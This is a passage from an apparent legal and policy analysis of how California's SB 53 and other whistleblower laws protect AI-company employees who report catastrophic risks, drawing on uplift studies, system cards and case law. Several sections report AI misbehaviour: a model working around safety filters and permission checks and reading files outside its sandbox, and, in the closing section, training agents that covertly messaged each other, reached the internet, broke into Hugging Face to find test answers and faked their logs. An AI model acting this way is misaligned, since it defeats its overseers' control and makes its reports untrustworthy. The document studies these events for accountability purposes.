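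Psychological harm fits the EU's rules much better than California's. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and serious harm to one user's health can count as a serious incident. The employee's case is weaker if users have become dependent on the chatbot without being manipulated. The company could then argue that its system isn't banned, and that the risk isn't systemic because older and weaker chatbots have the same effect. The employee would still have a breach to report if the company knew its model had contributed to a user's hospitalization and did not tell the AI Office.

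## Can an engineer know that the legal threshold has been met?

An engineer usually can't know that the threshold has been met, at least before anyone is hurt. Engineers at an AI company can see test results, logs and missing safeguards, but whether a danger is a catastrophic risk depends on how likely the harm is, how much the model would contribute, how many people would be hurt, and whether it would all happen in one incident. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a "difficult-to-calculate bar". But California requires only that employees have reasonable cause to believe a danger meets the definition, not that they know it does. Safety staff are in a better position to form that belief than almost anyone else.

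### What an engineer can observe

The table sets invented examples of what an engineer might see beside the questions that would remain open.

| Part of the definition | What the engineer sees | What the engineer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Testers got past the model's safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts | How many people will try to misuse the model, and how many will succeed |
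| Material contribution | The model corrected a mistake in a tester's plan | Whether an attacker would have found the mistake anyway |
| More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | The plan involves a toxic gas | How much gas an attacker could make, and how many people would be nearby |
| Single incident | Every copy of the model has the same flaw | Whether failures in many places would be one incident or several |
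| Model behaviour | The model read files outside its test environment | Whether it evaded control, and whether that could lead to harm on this scale |

Even the number in the first row doesn't give the engineer a probability of harm. If safeguards fail in 3 of 200 attempts, or 1.5 percent of the time, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 53 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the company blocks the account after three attempts, the chance falls to about 4 percent, but the engineer who ran the test may not know how quickly the company blocks accounts. An attacker who gets past the safeguards still has to build a weapon and use it.

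### A worked estimate

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an engineer fears that a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The engineer guesses that five groups attempt such an attack each year, that 20 percent of them use this model, and that its help raises a group's chance of success by one percentage point:

Yearly risk = attempts × share using the model × added chance of success

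5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.01

That is one additional attack per century, on average. But each of the three guesses could easily be three times too high or three times too low. If all three are that much too high, the yearly risk is about 0.0004, or one attack in 2,700 years. If all three are that much too low, it is 0.27, or about one attack every four years. All three are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 0.0015 to 0.07 is more realistic, though the top of that range is still about 45 times the bottom.

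SB 53 doesn't specify which of these values is "material". It also doesn't specify the period over which to measure the risk, and a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to almost 10 percent over ten years.

The answer also depends on what counts as a contribution. Suppose each group has a 10 percent chance of success without the model and an 11 percent chance with it. The yearly risk is 0.01 if only the additional successful attacks count, but 0.11 (5 × 0.2 × 0.11) if every successful attack in which the model gave substantial help counts. The words "materially contribute" seem closer to the second reading, because they don't require that the attack would have failed without the model. Anthropic acknowledged a similar difficulty in its February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models. It wrote that AI's share of the damage from a weapons attack would depend on the case, including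 what the attacker would otherwise have done.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report divides the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, into three factors: the probability of a problem, the expected harm, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but adds "if you could measure these things".

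A danger with more expected deaths is not necessarily more likely to qualify. Compare two more invented dangers:

| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Can it be a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger A | 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 | Yes, if the chance is "material" |
| Danger B | 50 percent | 40 | 20 | No |

An engineer who ranked dangers by expected deaths would deal with Danger B first, but Danger B would not meet the legal threshold even if it were certain to happen.

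The number of people a danger could hurt is rarely certain. An engineer might think that an attack would most likely hurt 20 people but had a 5 percent chance of hurting more than 50. That 5 percent could be enough, because the definition covers a risk of harm on this scale even if a smaller harm is more likely. This helps employees, since many serious dangers could turn out worse than expected. But the employer would argue that the chance of the worse outcome was too small to be material.

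### What tests show about biological and chemical weapons

Companies and researchers try to measure "uplift", which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with other tools. Uplift comes closest to the third number in the worked estimate, the added chance of success, but results depend heavily on the task.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on biology questions and computer-based tasks. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Participants who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the question sets without AI, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

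The advantage was much smaller in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models without safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

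So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have helped people substantially or hindered them slightly. People with models tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

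Two engineers could reach very different estimates if each relied on a different kind of test. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that an attacker without AI has a 1 percent chance of success. Multiplying this by 1.4 adds 0.4 percentage points, which makes the yearly risk in the worked example 0.004. Multiplying it by 4.16 adds about three points, which makes the risk 0.03. Neither multiplier is really suitable, because the studies measured accurate answers and successful laboratory tasks, not successful attacks. Both studies also used models from 2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

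An Amazon study tested plans for attacks on about the scale of the legal threshold. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected plans from 527 non-experts, some with access to an unreleased model. The goal in each chemical, biological and radiological scenario was to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts rated the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

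The Amazon study defined "material uplift" as a statistically significant improvement in a rating of at least a tenth of the rating scale. The improvement had to appear both among people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and among people who used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then changed the model's training and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds when the researchers retested it.

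An engineer can't simply apply this meaning of "material" to the statute, because it describes an improvement in a plan, not a risk or a contribution to harm. The study found no material uplift for biological weapons, but experts still gave the plans written with the model's help an average chance of at least 2.6 percent of causing mass casualties. An employee could reasonably call that a material risk if someone was likely to attempt an attack. But the 2.6 percent is a judgment about plans nobody carried out, and it applies only once someone has decided to attack.

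Experts can also disagree about the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 before their September release, reports that three chemistry experts rated the model's help with catastrophic scenarios on a scale of 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Engineers who worked with different experts could honestly have formed opposite beliefs about the model's risk.

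Automated tests produce more precise scores, but what those scores mean is also uncertain. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology exam on which experts averaged 0.221. It was also tested on designing virus DNA that could get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, and it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

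### What tests show about cyberattacks and loss of control

The September system card describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as stronger at cyber tasks than any model Anthropic had released before. They can, for example, find and exploit software flaws. But the legal definition covers only unsupervised cyberattacks, and a test of skill doesn't show whether a person would be supervising a real attack.

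Evidence from real misuse can reveal more about a model's contribution. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, looking at the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. Such a comparison could help an engineer show that a model made an attack worse. But if people directed the attack closely, the same evidence would also show that the attack fell outside the definition.

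Logs can give more direct evidence that a model evades control. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs the company monitored during internal use. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task and showed no sign of a goal of its own. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. An engineer who found a log of such behaviour could show that a model had got around a control. To show a catastrophic risk, the engineer would also have to explain how similar behaviour could foreseeably lead to harm on the scale set by the statute.

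### When a company can't rule an ability out

AI companies face the same uncertainty and sometimes act as if a model has a dangerous ability because they can't rule it out. Anthropic uses the label "CB-1" for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It wrote in its September system card that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has reached this level. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as if it has, and protects it with filters, access controls and security against theft. Anthropic believes these measures make the risk low, "but still not negligible".

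The summary at the front of the same document is more definite. In it, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, though it expresses some uncertainty about its overall judgment on these weapons. If an engineer quoted the summary as evidence that the model has these capabilities, the company's lawyer could quote the later pages as evidence that nobody knows whether it does.

Anthropic's next level, "CB-2", covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of this level but called the decision "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2. An outside assessment, *Review of the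 CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with this conclusion but criticizes its heavy reliance on the subjective judgment of what may be fewer than ten experts. The assessment found no sign that an independent party had checked the result.

A test can also stop being able to rule out an ability as models improve. In Anthropic's February report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of AI research tasks. Only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not do such a researcher's job, partly because none of the 16 technical employees it surveyed thought the model could probably become a replacement for one within three months.

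An employee could use a company's precautions as evidence that the company foresaw a danger. The company would reply that preparing for an ability a model might have doesn't prove that the model has it. The employee has the better argument on foreseeability, since the company had described the risk in writing and spent money on it. But the precautions don't show that the risk was material, and if they work well, they reduce it.

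### Why crossing a capability threshold isn't proof

CB-1 and CB-2 are examples of capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger further safeguards. METR is an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and includes a tiered system of this kind.

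SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds for identifying capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" (quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). A model that could pose such a risk doesn't necessarily pose one now. Suppose a company finds that a new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. The model has crossed the threshold even if the company deletes it the same day and removes the danger. Releasing it with weak filters would make the danger much greater, although the model's ability would be the same.

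Companies often measure what a model can do separately from its safeguards. Anthropic ran some of its weapons tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, because refusals can hide a model's abilities. The result can justify stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user could get the same help from the released product.

A company's idea of a catastrophe may also differ from the statute's. The CB-1 threshold refers to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and has no casualty figure. In February, Anthropic wrote that chemical attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic levels. Many small attacks might fail SB 53's single-incident test, however high their combined casualties. But one chemical attack that seriously injured 51 people would be enough to meet the casualty threshold,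 though it might be far smaller than the disasters Anthropic had in mind.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In its August report, the company acknowledged that its models might give attackers significant help but concluded that they didn't meet the new threshold. The change altered what the company must do under its own policy, not how dangerous its models are. A danger can also meet the legal definition when no threshold has been crossed, for example because the company's tests missed it.

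A written finding by the company's own experts that a model has crossed a threshold is still valuable evidence for an employee, because an engineer would struggle to establish alone what the model can do. If the framework promises safeguards at that threshold and the company hasn't installed them, the employee can also report a violation without estimating casualties.

### What one employee can see

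Each employee sees only part of the evidence. A tester who gets weapons advice from an unfiltered model may not know how well the filters work, and the engineer who maintains the filters may not know what the tester found. In the worked estimate, a colleague who monitors accounts might have some idea of how many attackers use the model. Probably nobody at the company knows how many groups are planning attacks, although an intelligence agency might.

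Employees may also believe a safeguard is working when it isn't. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so staff who checked the usual records would have found nothing wrong.

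Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the filters were still off when it published its February report, which rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" without considering these platforms. In August it corrected that rating to "low". An engineer who disputed the rating in February would have been right, but would probably not have known that the filters were off, which was the strongest reason to dispute it.

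Even senior staff with broad access can disagree about how large a risk is. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had a Claude model check the draft against internal messages and documents, and published the resulting review. According to The Next Web, the review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

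A thorough check requires more information than most employees could gather alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report. Some companies share such material widely with their staff; Anthropic, for example, made the text it had removed from another risk report available to its technical employees in general. Those employees could therefore judge that report much better than an outsider, although a recruiter or an accountant might not have the same access.

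The legal terms create a separate problem. An engineer may know exactly how often a filter fails but not know what "material" means in law, or whether a model's conduct would be murder if a human did it. A lawyer can help with those questions but may not understand the test results. The engineer may also hesitate to show the results to an outside lawyer because of a confidentiality agreement.

### Why the law might still work

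The strongest argument for California's approach is that somebody has to judge these dangers, and safety staff are probably best placed to do it. The Institute for Law & AI counts this as an advantage of limiting the danger clause to covered employees, because their reports should be better informed. These employees know which tests the company ran, which results surprised the testers and which safeguards managers decided to skip, while a state official would normally start out knowing much less.

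The clause also doesn't require an employee to produce a measured probability such as 0.01. The Institute describes "reasonable cause to believe" as a standard that generally favours whistleblowers. An engineer could meet it with a sensible explanation of how the harm might happen, supported by test results, even if the probability remained very uncertain. How much error the courts allow is a separate question.

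For the largest dangers, the casualty figure is not much of an obstacle. An engineer worried about a virus that spreads easily can be confident that one release could seriously harm more than 50 people. The likelihood of a release is harder to judge, but the definition sets no minimum probability, which may help the employee.

Disagreement among experts can also help. If two of three chemistry experts think a model is as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, an engineer who agrees with them has a reasonable basis for that belief, even if the third expert later turns out to be right. An employer would find it easier to attack a belief that nobody else with relevant knowledge shared.

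These arguments are much weaker for dangers close to the threshold. Even the best-placed engineer may have no good reason to think an attack would seriously injure 80 people rather than 30. Expertise doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of novices without models and 27 percent of those with them would complete the core tasks. The first prediction was nearly twice the actual rate, and the second was about five times the actual rate.

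California's legislature also expected evidence about AI risks to be scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policies while AI is changing quickly. An employee's early warning could be part of that evidence, but the danger clause protects the warning only if the employee already has good grounds for it.

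## How wrong can an employee be and still be protected?

California law protects an employee who is wrong about a danger if the mistake was honest and reasonable. Courts have applied that rule for years to reports of illegal conduct. It is less clear how far the rule covers a mistake about the definition of catastrophic risk, such as warning of a danger to 60 people that turns out to threaten 40.

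### An honest belief with facts behind it

SB 53's danger clause, section 1107.1, shares the phrase "reasonable cause to believe" with California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, so decisions on the older statute are the best guide to the new one. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (Liu, 2023), the California Supreme Court held that this phrase requires "objective reasonableness". To be protected, an employee must believe their own report, and that belief must be reasonable. A report that involves only a disagreement over policy or a discretionary decision isn't protected.

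In the Ninth Circuit case *Christopher Veto v. The Boeing Company* (2026), a worker lost because he had too few facts to support his suspicion. Veto had made about 14 complaints of smelling marijuana at work. Investigators smelled nothing and saw no drug equipment or impaired staff. Veto confirmed that fourteen people who worked near the colleague he suspected had not indicated any suspicion, and he admitted that he had never seen anyone use or possess the drug. The judges decided that no jury could find his belief reasonable, so he lost without a trial. The decision isn't binding precedent, but an employer could make the same argument against an engineer who kept reporting that a model was hiding its abilities after colleagues had repeated the tests and found nothing.

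Colleagues' agreement can help show that an employee's belief was reasonable. In Killgore v. SpecPro (Ninth Circuit, 2022), an employee thought his team was breaking federal law by leaving past helicopter operations out of an environmental assessment. Other team members may have thought so too, and the court left it to a jury to decide whether his belief was reasonable. The court also rejected the employer's argument that no violation could have happened yet. At an AI company, a message from a colleague who interpreted the same log the same way might be enough to get a case to trial.

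Courts also consider what the employee was trained to know. In *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), the U.S. Department of Labor's review board said that the federal law on corporate fraud protects what a reasonable person "with the same training and experience" would have believed. If California courts do the same, a recruiter could reasonably misread a virology score that a biologist should have understood. But SB 53's danger clause protects only covered employees, which recruiters probably aren't, and most of the people it does protect would have to meet a specialist's standard.

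A company can't defeat a claim under section 1102.5 by showing that it already knew about the problem. In Kolla's, a bartender complained to a nightclub's owner that he owed her wages, and he fired her. A state appeals court held that she had "disclosed" nothing because the owner already knew he hadn't paid her, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. Section 1107.1 also refers to "disclosing information", so the same rule should apply to an engineer who reports the company's own test results, or who is the second person to report them.

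### Mistakes about the law

In December 2025, a California appeals court protected an employee who had misunderstood a statute. Manuel Contreras thought his employer was breaking the state's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. The act only forbids pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras didn't think any of these explained his pay. His employer fired him after he complained. A jury found for him on the whistleblower claim, the trial judge threw out that verdict, and the appeals court restored it (Plaintiff Magazine, *Prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers*, 2026).

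Contreras had good reasons for his mistake. A deputy labor commissioner had told him there might be a violation, and the state's published answers to common questions were easy to misread. The judges acknowledged that they understood those answers correctly because they had years of legal training. Contreras had left school after the 10th grade, according to the National Law Review. He had also pointed to a real statute, rather than complaining that his pay was unfair and assuming some law must forbid it.

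An AI engineer is a technical expert but a layperson in law, so a court might expect the engineer to know that 3 failures in 200 tests is weak evidence of a trend, but not to know how judges interpret "materially contribute". The engineer's case would be stronger if a lawyer or an official had agreed beforehand with the engineer's interpretation of that phrase.

### Mistakes about the definition

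Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". This provision has two plausible readings.

Under the broad reading, an employee can be wrong about anything in that sentence, including whether the danger fits the definition, and still be protected. The narrow reading allows reasonable mistakes about the facts, but the court decides for itself whether the facts, as the employee understood them, would amount to a catastrophic risk. The table applies both readings to four hypothetical mistakes.

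| What the engineer believes | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model escaped its test environment and could cause a mass-casualty attack, but the log was faulty | Protected, if the belief was reasonable | Protected, if the belief was reasonable |
| A single attack could seriously injure 60 people, but the true figure is 40 | Protected, if the estimate was reasonable | Probably protected, because the number is a question of fact |
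| A cyberattack counts even if a person approves every step | Possibly protected | Not protected |
| At most 40 people are at risk, which ought to be enough | Not protected | Not protected |

The broad reading fits the grammar better, because "reasonable cause to believe" comes before the whole description of the danger. Contreras's case supports it too, since he was wrong about what the law covered, not about what his colleagues earned. Liu also noted that courts interpret the Labor Code liberally in favor of employees.

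An employer would answer that Contreras was about reports of violations, whereas for reports of danger the legislature wrote a detailed definition and deliberately excluded some risks. Those limits would mean less if employees who reasonably misunderstood them were still protected. The employer could add that safety specialists at a wealthy company have better access to legal advice than Contreras did. The employee seems to have the better argument, but it helps most where the wording is unclear, as with "single incident" or "meaningful human oversight", and not where it is clear, since nobody could reasonably read "more than 50" to include 40.

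While SB 53 was still a draft, campaigners asked what would happen to an employee who had reason to expect only $500 million of damage. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* noted that a danger that ends in catastrophe might at first "just 'look odd'", and asked the legislature to protect any good-faith report, even if the risk later fell below the threshold. The final law kept "reasonable cause". It has been in force for less than a year, and no court appears to have settled how to read that phrase.

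### Whether the report has to mention the definition

Engineers rarely describe risks in statutory terms. An email might warn that a model "could help someone gas a train station" without mentioning 50 people, a single incident or expert-level assistance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law on corporate fraud, raised a similar problem because it protects reports about specific offences, such as mail fraud and securities fraud.

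Earlier decisions required the employee's complaint to relate "definitively and specifically" to an offence on the list, according to McGuireWoods' *Department of Labor Ruling Significantly Broadens Whistleblower Protections*. In Sylvester, two employees of the research company Parexel had raised concerns about false reporting in drug testing, and a judge dismissed their claims because they hadn't described fraud against shareholders. The U.S. Department of Labor's board reversed the dismissal. It held that the statute requires only a reasonable belief, that employees don't have to explain to their managers why the belief is reasonable, and that they may report a violation that is likely but hasn't happened yet.

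The change had critics. One opinion in a later federal appeal, *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch* (Cetient), describes the board as in effect telling the Parexel employees "good enough." An employer can fairly object that it may not recognize a vague complaint as legally protected. But any AI company would understand the danger from the train-station email, even if the engineer had never read SB 53.

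Sylvester doesn't bind California courts, and it concerns violations of law. Even under Sylvester, the employee still needs a reasonable belief about the right subject. An engineer who never thought about how many people could be hurt would have trouble showing in court that they believed the number was above 50.

### When a danger is specific and substantial

California's danger clause requires the danger to be "specific and substantial" as well as to result from a catastrophic risk. The general laws of New York and Illinois use nearly the same phrase. So does the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees and has produced most of the useful decisions.

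The leading case is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (Prost, 2008). Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post and a congressional aide in 2003 that her force needed more money, and her agency dismissed her in July 2004. A federal board treated her statements as a policy disagreement. The Federal Circuit sent the case back because someone who disagrees with a policy may also be disclosing a danger that results from it.

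Prost listed three factors for judging such a danger:

- **Likelihood:** a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" doesn't qualify.
- **Timing:** harm in the near future counts for more than harm in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm:** worse consequences make the danger more substantial.

The first two factors help determine whether the danger is specific, and the third whether it is substantial. Prost also quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An official who says that the Environmental Protection Agency isn't doing enough for the environment is making a general criticism, but a nuclear engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is disclosing a danger.

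At an AI company, "we are moving too fast" resembles the first example. "The filter on the model we release on Friday fails when users write in Welsh" is closer to the second, though the engineer would still have to say what harm could follow.

The likelihood factor could make it harder to protect reports about the risks SB 53 was written to cover. A one-in-2,000 chance that a model helps someone kill 10,000 people might be "material" under the definition of catastrophic risk because the consequences are so large, but an employer could still call the danger too improbable to be specific. Prost didn't set a minimum probability or say how to weigh a tiny chance against enormous harm. The engineer would do better to show a particular weakness that exists now than to rely on the size of the possible disaster.

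Timing could also matter, because a warning about a model the company plans to train in two years is much weaker than the same warning about one customers already use.

Chambers eventually won. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Teresa C. Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011) describes a second appeal in which the court held that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger by saying that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway often patrolled by two officers instead of the recommended four. Traffic accidents on one road would fall far short of California's casualty figure, so the ruling is more helpful to employees in New York and Illinois. California courts don't have to follow federal decisions on the phrase, though Liu called parallel federal whistleblower law "instructive" in Kolla's.

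### New York before and after 2022

New York used to require employees suing under section 740 of the Labor Law to prove an actual violation. In Bordell v. General Electric (1996), the state's highest court held that a reasonable belief in one wasn't enough. Under that standard, an engineer who reported a missing safety test would have had no claim if an exception, however obscure, meant the test wasn't required.

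An amendment to New York's law that took effect in January 2022 replaced this with a reasonable-belief test. The test applies separately to violations and to dangers, so an employee can be reasonably wrong about either and still be protected. Employees also have less to get wrong under this law. If an engineer fears for 60 people when only 40 are at risk, the mistake probably doesn't matter, because 40 people can still face a substantial and specific danger.

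Under a third, even stricter reading of SB 53, similar to the old New York rule, a report would qualify only if the catastrophic risk it described actually existed. The words "reasonable cause to believe" make that reading very hard to defend.

### Good faith and the anonymous channel

Under both SB 53 and Illinois's AI act, employees can use the anonymous internal channel if they report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for their concern.

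Suppose an engineer sees a log in which a model seems to be copying itself to an outside server, and immediately reports it through the channel. The activity was a planned test, which a colleague could have explained in five minutes. The engineer was honest and used the channel correctly, but if the company identifies and demotes the engineer, its lawyers will argue that a specialist should have checked first. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters, especially if few employees have access to the channel, and notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying. Checking first would strengthen the engineer's case, but asking around could also reveal who sent the report.

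Other laws narrow the gap to different degrees. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that Illinois's general whistleblower statute requires only a "good faith belief" in a substantial and specific danger, and that a federal railroad law also protects good-faith reports of hazardous conditions. An Illinois engineer who fails the AI act's stricter test may still win under the general statute if the report went to a recipient listed in that statute. California's general statute wouldn't help the engineer with the misleading log, because it too requires reasonable cause and covers only violations.

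California does apply a good-faith test to complaints about unsafe working conditions, but Veto also sued under that law and lost. The Ninth Circuit found that his complaints were mainly about moving his desk or working from home and expressed no concern about safety. An engineer could face the same objection if they mostly asked for more computing time and mentioned danger only in one line at the end.

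### When reporting dangers is the job

A safety tester who finds that a model can help make a nerve agent is supposed to tell a manager. If the manager responds by removing the tester from the project, the company may argue that the report was part of the tester's job and therefore wasn't whistleblowing. Lawyers call such reports "duty speech", and Ganz and Koch warn that US states don't protect them consistently.

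The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010) explains that, under the law of the time, federal employees who disclosed a danger also had to meet other conditions to be protected, such as avoiding normal channels for some disclosures. An employee could therefore lose protection by reporting a problem in the way the employer expected.

California's general statute protects a report of a violation "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, has no such wording. An employer could argue that the legislature knew how to protect reports made as part of an employee's job and chose not to do so for reports of danger.

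That would be an odd result. The danger clause covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address risk, and it lists managers as recipients of their reports. If routine warnings didn't count, the clause would protect almost nothing these employees tell their managers. A court would therefore probably reject the employer's argument. Until one does, a tester has a safer claim if they can also identify a breach of the company's framework, because the general statute's wording on job duties then applies.

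### Proving retaliation

Under section 1107.1, an employee who was punished after making a protected report must show that the report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it played some part in the decision. The employee must show this by a preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not. The company must then prove that it would have done the same thing for legitimate and independent reasons, by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard.

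Chambers won at this second stage. The courts had upheld three charges of misconduct against her, including disclosing budget discussions to a reporter, but the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board found that her agency hadn't proved it would have acted on them without her protected disclosure. In January 2011, six and a half years after her dismissal, the Board ordered the agency to cancel her removal.

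A county employee named Lampkin proved the elements of a claim under section 1102.5, but he received no damages because the county convinced the jury that it would have made the same decision anyway. The trial judge still awarded him $450,000 in legal fees and costs. An appeals court reversed that award in July 2025 because he hadn't brought a "successful action", according to Littler's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* and Proskauer. Section 1107.1 uses the same phrase in its fee provision, so an AI employee could be right about the danger, prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, and still have a large legal bill if the employer shows it would have dismissed them anyway.

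Anonymity makes the first stage harder because a company can't retaliate for a report if nobody there knows or suspects who made it. An anonymous reporter therefore has to show that managers knew or suspected who they were. Timing may be the best evidence. Ganz and Koch recommend presuming retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, a rule modeled on an earlier California law, SB 497. Section 1107.1 has no such presumption.

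### What an employee can recover

A temporary court order may be the most useful remedy, because a judge can grant it before the employee has lost a year's income. Under section 1107.1, the judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking. The order could keep someone in their job while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend it. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

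An employee who wins can also recover damages and legal fees. Lost equity is a large part of the damages at an AI company. It would be roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year for the median engineer at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures that Ganz and Koch cite. They think employees can probably recover equity under existing case law, but they want statutes to provide for this expressly. They also recommend letting whistleblowers who would otherwise lose their visas stay in the country temporarily, which SB 53 doesn't do.

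California's civil penalty for retaliation is small by comparison, at up to $10,000 per violation. That maximum has applied to companies since a 2003 amendment, and SB 53 didn't raise it. The money went to the state when Liu wrote the Kolla's decision in 2023, but Ganz and Koch report that it now goes to the employee. The maximum is less than a week's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. A company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes.

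The same company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the $10,000 penalty won't deter large developers from retaliating, though it thinks other things could, such as a lawsuit by the employee.

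## How do the definitions apply to the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during hacking tests. A California official said that OpenAI's incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, even though its models had attacked another company without human direction. An employee who had predicted that attack would probably have had a weak claim to protection for reporting a danger, and perhaps a stronger claim for reporting a violation of law.

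### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May. During training, AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident response the next day. Its leaders didn't know the agents had been leaving each other messages. They closed some of the routes the agents had used, and hacking tests resumed.

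Starting on 10 July, agents working on one of those tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 joined the attack. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behaviour, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

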